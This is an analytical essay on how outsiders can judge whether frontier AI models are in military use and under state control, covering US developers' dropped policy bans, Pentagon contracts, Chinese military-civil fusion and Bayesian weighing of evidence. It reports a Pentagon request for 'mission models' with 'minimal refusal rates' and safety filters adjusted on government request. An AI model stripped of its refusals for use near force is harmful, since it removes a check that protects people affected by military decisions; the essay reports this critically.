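# Defense Ties and State Control of Frontier AI Developers as Signs of Military Use

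## The developers, the militaries and what counts as military use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. For years the best-known frontier developers had public rules against some or all military work, but they have since dropped or narrowed those rules. Several now supply the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon; the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), including on its classified networks. Chinese developers work under a government that draws civilian technology into military development through a policy called military-civil fusion.

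Outsiders cannot observe how either country's forces use the models, so they have to rely on signs such as a contract notice, a changed policy page, a court filing or a retired general on a company's board. A sign can make military use more or less likely, but it doesn't prove it or rule it out. The same sign can also be relevant to two different claims, that a model is moving closer to the use of force and that the state is gaining control of the company behind it. People often confuse these claims.

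### The companies and their customers

The four American developers that matter most here are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). Elon Musk has merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. Official lists of frontier companies are longer. In a May 2026 release, the War Department announced agreements to put AI on classified networks with eight "frontier" companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department uses the term loosely, since Oracle mostly rents out computing and NVIDIA mostly sells chips.

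The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. All four have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's help or knowledge.

The American military buys AI through more than one office. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes several other bodies involved in military AI. The Defense Innovation Unit brings Silicon Valley firms into military projects, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency works with satellite and drone imagery, and the combatant commands plan and run operations in a region or in a field such as cyber. Models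 also reach the military inside the products of contractors such as the data company Palantir, so the lack of a direct contract between a developer and the Pentagon is little evidence that the military does not use the developer's models.

In China the main customer is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, along with the military universities and state-owned arms makers linked to it.

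### How the bans went

Google's ban on some uses of its AI grew out of a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military. In 2018 the company confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later, AP reported, it pledged to keep its AI out of weapons and out of surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, when it posted new principles (AFP report in Fortune, 2025). In the post announcing the change, *Responsible AI*, Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in developing it. Its principles no longer list forbidden applications. Google instead weighs benefits against risks for each piece of work, and considers whether the work needs bespoke research or only widely available technology.

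OpenAI's rule was broader, and the company changed it more quietly. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policies forbade "weapons development" and "military and warfare". A rewrite that week, which The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) brought to public attention, kept a ban on weapons but dropped the words about the military. A spokesperson said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told the outlet that the new wording could leave room to support military operations as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense, a prediction that has held up well. She thought this distinction disingenuous because it treats a weapon as separate from the larger system it belongs to, which includes command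 and control.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, still prohibits customers from using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use". But it allows national security work with the company's review and approval, and OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions to the other rules. The policies don't specify what OpenAI might approve. That is covered in a separate document, the Principles for National Security Partnerships, which OpenAI published in July 2026. The principles don't rule out offensive operations or targeting; uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" but get heightened scrutiny.

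OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the post that accompanied the principles, lists three contractual limits on the company's Pentagon work: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The company calls these limits consistent with the principles, but the two match less closely than that suggests. Under the principles, "appropriate human judgment" does not require a human decision on every action, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints. The principles might therefore allow software that picks individual targets within those constraints. Whether the contract would also allow it depends on what counts as directing an autonomous weapon under its terms.

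Other developers have made similar arrangements. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers. Anthropic kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon has since excluded it as a supply chain risk, a designation that a federal appeals court upheld in September 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Google's classified agreement of April 2026 permits "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. One clause adds that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not" (a weaker term than "may not") be used for, mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control.

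So the published policy mainly governs ordinary customers, while contracts set the terms for the Pentagon. The public can see only parts of those contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27, 2026 OpenAI amendment, which a lawsuit had made public.

The policy changes came before the contracts, by about eighteen months for OpenAI and five months for Google. That made them a useful early sign, though two cases are not many. They did not prove military use. The earlier bans had not been strong evidence against it either, since OpenAI was unwilling in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce its own.

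### Why a model is harder to read than a missile

The design of a general-purpose model doesn't show whether its use is military. The same model can shorten a memo, translate an intercepted message or sort a list of possible targets, and it may do all three through much the same text interface. Missiles are clearly military because they have one purpose, and a country that buys them has a production line, a test range and a budget line as evidence.

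"The Pentagon uses ChatGPT" could refer to either its general-use portal or its targeting system, because products with the same names are used in both. The portal, GenAI.mil, offered Gemini first and added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Ten days later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that troops on Maven had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Maven is the military's system for combining data from many sensors, and commanders use it, among other things, to find and choose targets. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's remarks and includes a warning that suppliers, security levels and methods of deployment differ from one workspace to another.

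Heavy use, like the name, is a poor guide to whether the use is military, because it can all be office work. For example, one official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another complained that they couldn't build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox, and that they got more done at home with a paid Claude account.

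Budgets are also an imprecise measure of military AI use. Toh and Ayoub give the example of the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomy and autonomous systems in 2026. The figure covers much more than AI, including the drones themselves. It also leaves out much AI spending, such as money for forecasting repairs, automating paperwork and building AI into other surveillance and weapons systems. The 2025 contracts that The Intercept obtained are also broad, covering prototypes for everything from logistics to "warfighting".

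### The level of military use

What counts as military use therefore depends on what happens to the model's output and what the developer changes for the customer. The first scale has five levels.

| Level | Name | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Office work | Drafting, summarizing, searching and coding that any large organization would do |
| 1 | Support | Intelligence analysis, planning and cyber work |
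| 2 | Targeting | The model is a component of a system that selects or engages targets |
| 3 | Military model | The developer or the customer trains or alters a model for military tasks |
| 4 | Military priorities | The developer directs research or computing power to military ends |

GenAI.mil is a clear example of office work. The evidence for support (level 1) comes from a developer itself. Anthropic said in its dispute with the Pentagon that defense and intelligence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

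The evidence for targeting (level 2) is thin. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". That phrase could mean that the model proposed targets, or that it summarized reports about targets people had already picked. Anthropic may not know which. When Bloomberg News asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

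A $100 million competition that the Defense Innovation Unit and a special operations group launched in January 2026 is harder to classify. It seeks software that directs swarms of drones on a commander's orders. Toh and Ayoub write that one successful entry plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. The model would not choose targets, but it would be a working part of the system. If the swarm selects or attacks targets, the case belongs at level 2, because the scale classifies the whole system rather than the individual component. Google withdrew from the contest in February after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. It then signed its broad classified agreement in April, which shows that a company can turn down one targeting project and still supply a model that the customer may use for another.

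Developers can alter a model for the military (level 3) slightly or heavily. Tom's Hardware reported that Google's agreement requires it to help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request. This is a weak instance because such adjustments can change what the model will answer without any new training. Anthropic went further by supplying what it calls custom models for national security customers.

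The 2025 contracts offer only weak evidence of military priorities (level 4). Under the contracts, the developers may receive briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", according to the text The Intercept published. Military needs could shape research through these briefings, but the contracts don't show that they have. A large training run or a research team that exists for a military purpose would be better evidence.

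Levels 0 to 2 describe where the output goes, while levels 3 and 4 describe what the developer builds, so a higher level doesn't always mean that a model is closer to the use of force. If Anthropic customized a model to summarize supply reports, that model would be at level 3 but further from any use of force than an off-the-shelf model inside a targeting system. Where both kinds of evidence exist, it is better to record both levels than only the higher one.

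The scale also leaves out how much a human decides. An officer may check each target in one level 2 system but only set the boundaries in another. Under OpenAI's principles, reviewers should separately consider a system's role in the targeting process, its "proximity to the use of force", and whether humans can effectively manage it.

### The degree of state control

The second scale is about the company. It has four steps.

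- **Customer.** The state buys, and either side can walk away.
- **Conditions.** The state ties its business or its goodwill to how the developer behaves, for instance by insisting on a contract clause that allows any lawful use.
- **Compulsion.** The developer must comply or face a legal penalty.
- **Ownership or command.** The state owns the developer or gives the orders on what it trains and for whom. This is nationalization in the full sense.

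A developer can work closely with a military without being controlled by the state. Under the 2025 contracts, the developers advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and The Intercept found that OpenAI's amendment provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. Such deep involvement bears on the level of military use. But in these arrangements the companies influence the state at least as much as it influences them, and on the scale of control such a developer may still be an ordinary supplier.

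The two scales can differ completely. An army that downloads an open-weight model can build it into a targeting system on its own computers, and the developer has no say in this and may not know about it. Militaries can also use closed models. In July 2026 the trade outlet C4ISRNET carried a report that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI systems for defense. China controls neither company, and Anthropic says that it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue.

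Conversely, a state can tighten its control over developers to improve safety. The companies that signed the Trump administration's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The accord is a mild condition because it is voluntary, but a binding version would place the developers higher on the scale of control without bringing any model closer to being a weapon.

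Even a military agency's involvement does not establish military use. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing of AI models, run by the National Security Agency. The agency is part of the Defense Department, but giving it access to a model for a safety check does not in itself put the model to military use.

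## How to judge what a sign is worth

Neither a contract nor a military agency's involvement settles whether a model is in military use, so the reader has to judge how much each one should change an estimate of that likelihood. Intelligence analysts have worked on this problem since the Cold War. Jack Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction*, a CIA article, starts from the observation that evidence is seldom conclusive and usually just makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The size of that change depends on how often the same evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were false, which people tend not to ask.

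The best-known method for judging what a sign is worth comes from Richards Heuer (1999), a CIA analyst, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* explains that evidence is diagnostic when it is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Heuer's example of weak evidence is a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but hardly helps identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause it. Many signs of military AI have the same weakness because a civilian model is easy to adapt for military use, as Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma*.

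### Writing the hypothesis down first

A testable hypothesis about military use needs a developer or model, a level of use and a date. An example is that in mid-2026 a particular model was part of a system that selects or engages targets (level 2). "The Pentagon uses frontier AI" is true but too vague to test. State control of the developer needs a separate hypothesis.

The alternative needs spelling out too. "The model does not support targeting" covers both a model that only drafts memos and one that summarizes intelligence reports. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, illustrates the problem with a large country that threatens a small neighbor, moves troops to the border and then invades. In hindsight, the troop movement looks like strong evidence of invasion. But an analyst who had already seen grim warnings and military alerts was comparing invasion with heavy pressure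 short of invasion, rather than with peace. Such pressure would also bring troops to the border, so the movement barely changed the odds.

Learning that a model has access to a classified network can make its use in targeting seem considerably more likely to someone who thought it might do only office work, but hardly more likely to someone who already knew it supported intelligence analysis.

Before looking at the evidence, the analyst then lists what they would expect to see if the hypothesis were true and what they would expect if it were false. A model inside a targeting system should have a funded place in the program and engineers assigned to it, and there may be a test report. A model that only does office work should produce user counts and training courses. Press releases, visits by generals and a large contract belong on both lists. Heuer recommends naming such signs in advance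 because that makes them harder to explain away when they appear. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has published similar lists for another purpose. Its *China's Advanced AI Research* includes indicators and keywords for monitoring Chinese work toward general AI.

### The arithmetic

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops deploy to a border, and an analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The ratio is 2. The rule for using it, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

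**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% therefore means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the prior probability that a developer's model supports targeting is 20%, and the developer then announces a defense contract. Perhaps 90% of developers whose models support targeting would have such a contract to announce, but so would 75% of the others, since militaries also buy office software. The likelihood ratio is 90/75, or 1.2, which raises the probability to about 23%. Now suppose that instead of the announcement, a budget document shows that the model has a funded role in a targeting program. That might be visible for 40% of developers whose models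 support targeting and 5% of the others, whose models might have a peripheral role or one that ends before anyone uses them. The likelihood ratio is 40/5, or 8, which raises the probability to about 67%.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Contract announcement | 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Funded role in a targeting program | 8 | 2.00 | 67% |
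| One contract announcement, wrongly counted three times | 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 | 0.43 | 30% |

The prior also matters. With a prior of 5%, the funded role raises the probability to only about 30%, while with a prior of 50% it raises it to 89%. Zlotnick concedes that some starting estimate is unavoidable. Two people who disagree about the conclusion should check whether they disagree about the strength of the sign or only about the prior.

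A sign's worth depends on how likely it is to appear as well as on its ratio. An official admission that a model had picked a target would be close to proof, but such admissions are so unlikely that waiting for one is a poor plan. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off for forecasts of AI risk in *Conditional Trees*, using a quantity called value of information, which combines how much an event would change a forecaster's mind with how likely the event is. They interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters, turned the answers into 75 questions, and had eight skilled forecasters rate them. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

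This is some reason to distrust the signs that get the most attention. But the study had only eight raters, and it measured how much they expected the events to change their minds, which may differ from how much the events should.

### Counting one event several times

Multiplying ratios works only when each sign adds information beyond the signs already counted. If three outlets report one contract announcement and a reader multiplies by 1.2 three times, the estimate rises to 30% instead of 23%. The error is far larger with strong signs. Treating three reports of the same funded role as independent would give a probability above 99%.

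It is easy to count the same evidence twice. The Intercept's account of Central Command using Claude for "target identification" came from the Wall Street Journal, so a reader who counts both has counted one report twice. The overlap is less obvious when separate signs share a cause. A developer might loosen its usage policy, hire a retired general and join a classified network all because of one decision to seek defense work. Once the first of these has happened, the others are less surprising whether or not the model supports targeting. The likelihood ratio for the second sign should therefore be calculated given that the first has already happened.

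Reminding people that clues overlap may not stop them from treating the clues as independent. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using Heuer's method tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. When the researchers made the redundancy more obvious, the tendency grew stronger. It is safer to trace every report to its origin and group the reports by event before assigning any ratios.

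The original report may also be wrong. Karvetski and Mandel recall the informant code-named Curveball, whose invented account of an Iraqi biological weapons program helped motivate the 2003 invasion. Even a modest risk of error can greatly weaken a strong sign. Suppose an anonymous source, rather than a budget document, reports the funded role, and that if no such role exists, there is still a 10% chance of a false report. The probability of a report is then 46% if the model supports targeting and 14.5% if it does not. The ratio falls from 8 to about 3.2, and the estimate from 67% to 44%.

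### Late signs and closed records

Some signs appear before military use and others long after it. OpenAI and Google changed their policies months before their 2025 contracts. The public cannot see US defense contract reports until 90 days after signature, so the lack of a record in the first weeks after a deal is rumored is not evidence against the deal.

Evidence also goes out of date. Zlotnick cites the Soviet Union's public assurance in the summer of 1962 that its military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed it should not have relied on it indefinitely, since governments change their minds. Similarly, Claude's work for defense agencies before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is good evidence about that period, but poor evidence about the months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Including a date in the hypothesis prevents most confusion between periods.

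The government can also remove contract records or restrict access to them. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* describes how once-public contract entries were removed. His *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars* reports that viewing records of other transaction agreements, a less fully disclosed type of defense contract, now requires a login. If the number of visible contracts falls after such a change, the military may still be buying as much as before. A fair comparison over time uses only the kinds of record that stayed public throughout.

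### Signs that someone had a reason to produce

Companies will advertise their defense work when they want defense revenue and play it down when it worries their customers. Officials' statements can also reflect their interests. When the Pentagon's technology chief said that troops on Maven found Grok faster than ChatGPT, his department was preparing to move its classified work off Anthropic's models and wanted to show that the replacements were good. His remark may well be accurate, but if he would have said much the same thing whether or not it was true, it is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

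Heuer draws the same contrast in a sample analysis of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993, using evidence he made up for the exercise. Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation fits every hypothesis, because he might not do what he says. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is about to retaliate. Heuer suggests noting how easily someone could conceal or fake each item and who would want to. By that test, a company's assignment of its own engineers to a targeting system is better evidence than its press release about "supporting the warfighter", and an admission that hurts the speaker is better than either.

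CSET notes in a brief on judging intentions in AI that private companies lead much of the innovation and may not want what their home government wants. A developer's boast about helping the army is therefore better evidence of the developer's sales strategy than of any decision by the army.

Some statements are meant to change what happens. In 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. Such a warning was more likely if shipments were coming, so a mechanical reading would raise the odds of shipments, even though Kennedy hoped to deter them. For such cases, Zlotnick advises imagining that the odds were even before the warning, estimating what they would be after it, and using that estimate as the ratio. The same method applies to a senator's demand that a developer stay out of targeting, because the demand might lead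 the developer to withdraw.

### What silence means in open and closed systems

Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the US intelligence community had reported no indication that a test would come soon. Heuer thought the analysts had confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. He advised that before analysts write that there is no evidence of something, they should ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if it were true.

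A missing sign also has a ratio, which is the probability of not seeing the sign if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of not seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In this second invented example, a sign has a ratio of 5 in both an open and a closed system, but is visible much more often in the open one.

| System (illustrative) | Sign visible if true | Sign visible if false | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not seen | A prior of 20% falls to |
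| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 80% | 16% | 5 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Closed | 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.92 | 19% |

If the sign appears, the probability rises to about 56% in either system. If it doesn't appear, the probability falls a lot in the open system but barely changes in the closed one.

The first row doesn't simply describe the United States and the second China, because the value of silence also depends on the kind of work. American companies publish blog posts, reporters interview officials and lawsuits bring out contracts, so silence about a large office deployment at the Pentagon would be fairly strong evidence that there was none, but it is much weaker evidence against a classified targeting program. Even unclassified work can be missing from public records. The Pentagon let the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and a counterintelligence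 office keep their unclassified contracts for fiscal years 2007 and 2008 out of the public database, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database*.

China has fewer of these outlets, but the PLA does publish some of its procurement. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. These are only the notices the PLA chose to publish, and outsiders don't know what share of its AI buying they represent. Comparing the number of signs from each country would therefore mostly measure differences in disclosure. Ten American signs may all come from two contracts that many outlets covered, while ten Chinese notices may be ten separate purchases, with an unknown number of others unpublished.

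Individual Chinese notices can also be more specific than American publicity. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA document requesting a DeepSeek-based command and control system for a cluster of unmanned vehicles. The request is very strong evidence that part of the PLA wants such a system, but weaker evidence that the PLA has one, because militaries request many things they never field. It is also weak evidence of state control over DeepSeek, because the PLA can run DeepSeek's open-weight models without the company's permission.

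Some people make the opposite mistake and treat silence as a sign of hidden strength. Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, told an audience in May 2025 that he assumed "their best is behind the curtain" in AI, and that Americans should always assume so (The Washington Times, 2025). That may be sensible for a military planner who has to prepare for the worst, but it fails as a method of estimation. If seeing a sign would raise the probability, not seeing it has to lower the probability at least a little. A belief that China hides its best systems belongs in the prior, where others can question it, and in a low estimate of the chance of seeing a sign.

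### The objection that the ratios are guesses

Nobody has data on how often developers with and without targeting work announce contracts. The 1.2 and the 8 are invented, and even careful estimates for a real developer would rest on a few cases and a lot of judgment. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, CIA staff who used the method acknowledged many limitations and described their work on the Middle East as less satisfying than their two other studies.

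Heuer's alternative avoids most of the numbers. The analyst lists the hypotheses and the evidence in a grid, marks which items are inconsistent with which hypotheses, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer's work is still widely influential, as Niemoczynski (2025) notes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, but the grid has performed poorly in tests. Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Those using the grid did no better on any test of coherent reasoning than those using no technique. The participants were not intelligence analysts, but in an earlier experiment that their paper cites, the grid made analysts' probability estimates less coherent and marginally less accurate. Heuer's questions about rival explanations are still worth asking, but the grid's scoring does not deserve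 much trust.

The evidence for explicit probabilities is somewhat better. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, intelligence analysts estimated the probabilities of two alternatives and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the one they had just called more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did, though being more consistent doesn't necessarily mean they were right more often.

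The main reply to the objection comes from Zlotnick, who argues that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, and that hiding the disagreement in words doesn't make it less serious. The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes a modern version of the numerical approach, in which people answer the same set of conditional questions so that others can see which events matter to each person.

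Suppose two readers start from the same 20% prior, but one gives the funded role a ratio of 8 and the other gives it 3. The first arrives at 67% and the second at 43%. Both think such a role would be visible for 40% of the developers whose models support targeting, but the first thinks it would also appear for 5% of other developers, while the second thinks about 13%. Past programs offer some evidence about which figure fits better, since the readers can look for companies that took a funded role and left before anyone used their model.

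## Reading a defense contract

A contract is usually the easiest sign for outsiders to check, but the headline dollar figure is often its least informative part. OpenAI's June 2025 award, agreement HQ0883-25-9-0012, is good practice because the official notice, the procurement record and some of the contract text are public. It helps to read an award in a fixed order: the type of agreement, the ceiling, the money committed, the account it comes from, the promised work, the buyer, and what may follow.

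### The type of agreement

The notice is a single paragraph in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), which lists the award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". An other transaction agreement (OTA) is a defense contract outside the normal procurement rules. Its flexible terms can attract companies new to defense work, but they also give the government less oversight of the contractor's costs, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office.

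"Prototype" has a broader meaning in law than in ordinary speech. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4022*, a summary of the governing statute, applies the term to pilots and agile software development as well as proofs of concept. Staff may therefore rely on a tool every day while its contract still lists it as a prototype.

The Pentagon's choice of an other transaction agreement (OTA) gives almost no evidence of how the military will use a model. GAO found that the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion through prototype OTAs in fiscal year 2024. GAO also reports that in March 2025 the defense secretary made OTAs the default for projects on the department's software acquisition pathway, and that in April the president ordered the department to prefer them. The Pentagon would probably use an OTA to acquire either a model for drafting memos or a model for sorting targets.

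News reports sometimes misidentify the type of award. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described the 2025 awards as indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency places orders as it needs them. An analyst who believed this would look for orders instead of checking the list of changes to each agreement.

### The ceiling and the money committed

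A contract's ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under it, and the obligation is the amount the Pentagon has legally committed so far. OpenAI's contract had a ceiling of $200 million. At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998, about 1% of the ceiling.

The other three awards came a month later with identical figures. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the recipients as Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. On the same day, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so AIQ Phase must be the name on xAI's award. A search of the notices for "xAI" would miss it. The four ceilings total $800 million, of which the Pentagon committed just under $8 million at signing.

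Agencies often commit money as the work proceeds, so obligating a small share of a contract's value at signing doesn't mean the contract is an experiment. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Air Force announced a $2.18 billion contract to replace the avionics in its T-6A aircraft and obligated $8.8 million, or 0.4%. Whether the obligations grow is more informative than the percentage at signing.

The amount obligated to OpenAI had hardly grown by the following spring. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, was last modified on March 31, 2026. It lists $2.0 million in total obligations and a potential award value of $1,999,999, an increase of one dollar. The $200 million figure appears only in the text of the original announcement. OpenAI may have received later payments or payments through classified channels, but the public record does not support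 the claim that it received $200 million.

The official notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for all four awards, but the database lists later end dates. An amendment moved the end date of OpenAI's award from June 15, 2026 to June 15, 2027. The other three ran to July 14, 2027 in the versions of their records last modified in August 2025 (HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* is Anthropic's). Anthropic also described its award as a two-year agreement. Each award's full term is therefore better given as two years, and the date in the notices probably refers to the first year of work. A reader relying on the notices alone would have concluded in August 2026 that all four awards had expired. Only Anthropic's had ended by then, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon had canceled it.

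### The kind of money

Congress gives the Pentagon separate accounts for research, procurement (buying equipment), and operations and maintenance (running costs). All four awards drew on fiscal 2025 research, development, test and evaluation funds, which fits their being prototypes. On the day of OpenAI's award, by comparison, the Navy paid for engineering on its AN/BYG-1 tactical control system with 61% research money and 39% procurement money.

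The account that funds a contract is only a clue to the contract's purpose. In July 2025 the Army used $9,972,000 of research funds to renovate buildings at a base in New Jersey, and operating funds can pay for office software subscriptions. If the Pentagon began paying for a model from its operating account, that would suggest the model had become part of regular work, but that work might be administrative, such as filling out travel forms, rather than close to the use of force.

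### What the companies agreed to do

Under the notice, OpenAI is to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", which excludes very little. OpenAI emphasized less warlike uses, such as analyzing acquisition data and supporting cyber defense, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, and these give more detail. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon and the companies are to share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the companies its AI adoption plans and benchmark datasets built around defense tasks. The companies advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and what they expect future models to do. Google also agreed to brief the department on how adversaries use AI.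 All four companies are to forecast the risks of future models, and their engineers and policy experts are to join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a scenario.

The datasets matter most for judging military use, because a developer could use them to measure and improve a model's performance on military work. That would be evidence of a model altered for the military (level 3), and it could happen without a large payment. The contracts also anticipate "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

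Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that under the terms, engineers work in lockstep with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The published language is milder. Intelligence analysis and cybersecurity are support work (level 1). "Autonomous systems" could mean armed drones, but it could also mean software agents, since the CDAO had announced the awards as a way to develop "agentic AI workflows". The documents are good evidence of close collaboration on the models themselves, but much weaker evidence that the collaboration includes selecting targets.

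Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to a different part of the contracts, under which companies forecast the risks of their own products. She considers this a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessments. Her objection is about who advises the state, so it matters to the relationship between the companies and the government even if every prototype is office software.

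Another deliverable to look for is a copy of the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behavior. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, told DefenseScoop that handing over weights would be "a big deal" because the government could then do much more than it can with access alone. Anthropic told the outlet it does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not answer the outlet's questions about the awards.

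Much of the rest of the contracts is missing from the released papers. Later versions added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions of them, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a redacted section on oversight, and the released Google and xAI papers have no equivalent section. This doesn't show that Google and xAI accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

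### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the released documents led to a dispute over whether it was a contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of the OpenAI agreement, labeled P00003. Its deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request.

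Several pieces of evidence suggested that both sides had signed the text with the clause. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed that the text with the clause was the executed one.

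Hours later the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation and days later said the document was not the final version. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. Neither party gave The Intercept the version they say they signed.

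It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. Its account is plausible, since a draft may carry the same number as the final version. The February 6 signature shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but not which one. But both parties had reason to disown the clause once it became public, and they could have settled the matter by releasing the signed page.

It is much clearer that the Pentagon wanted such a model, because OpenAI's denial depends on the Pentagon having asked for one. The undisputed February 27 contract also keeps the heading about testing and refining mission models, though everything under it is redacted. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI agreed to adapt models for the military (level 3).

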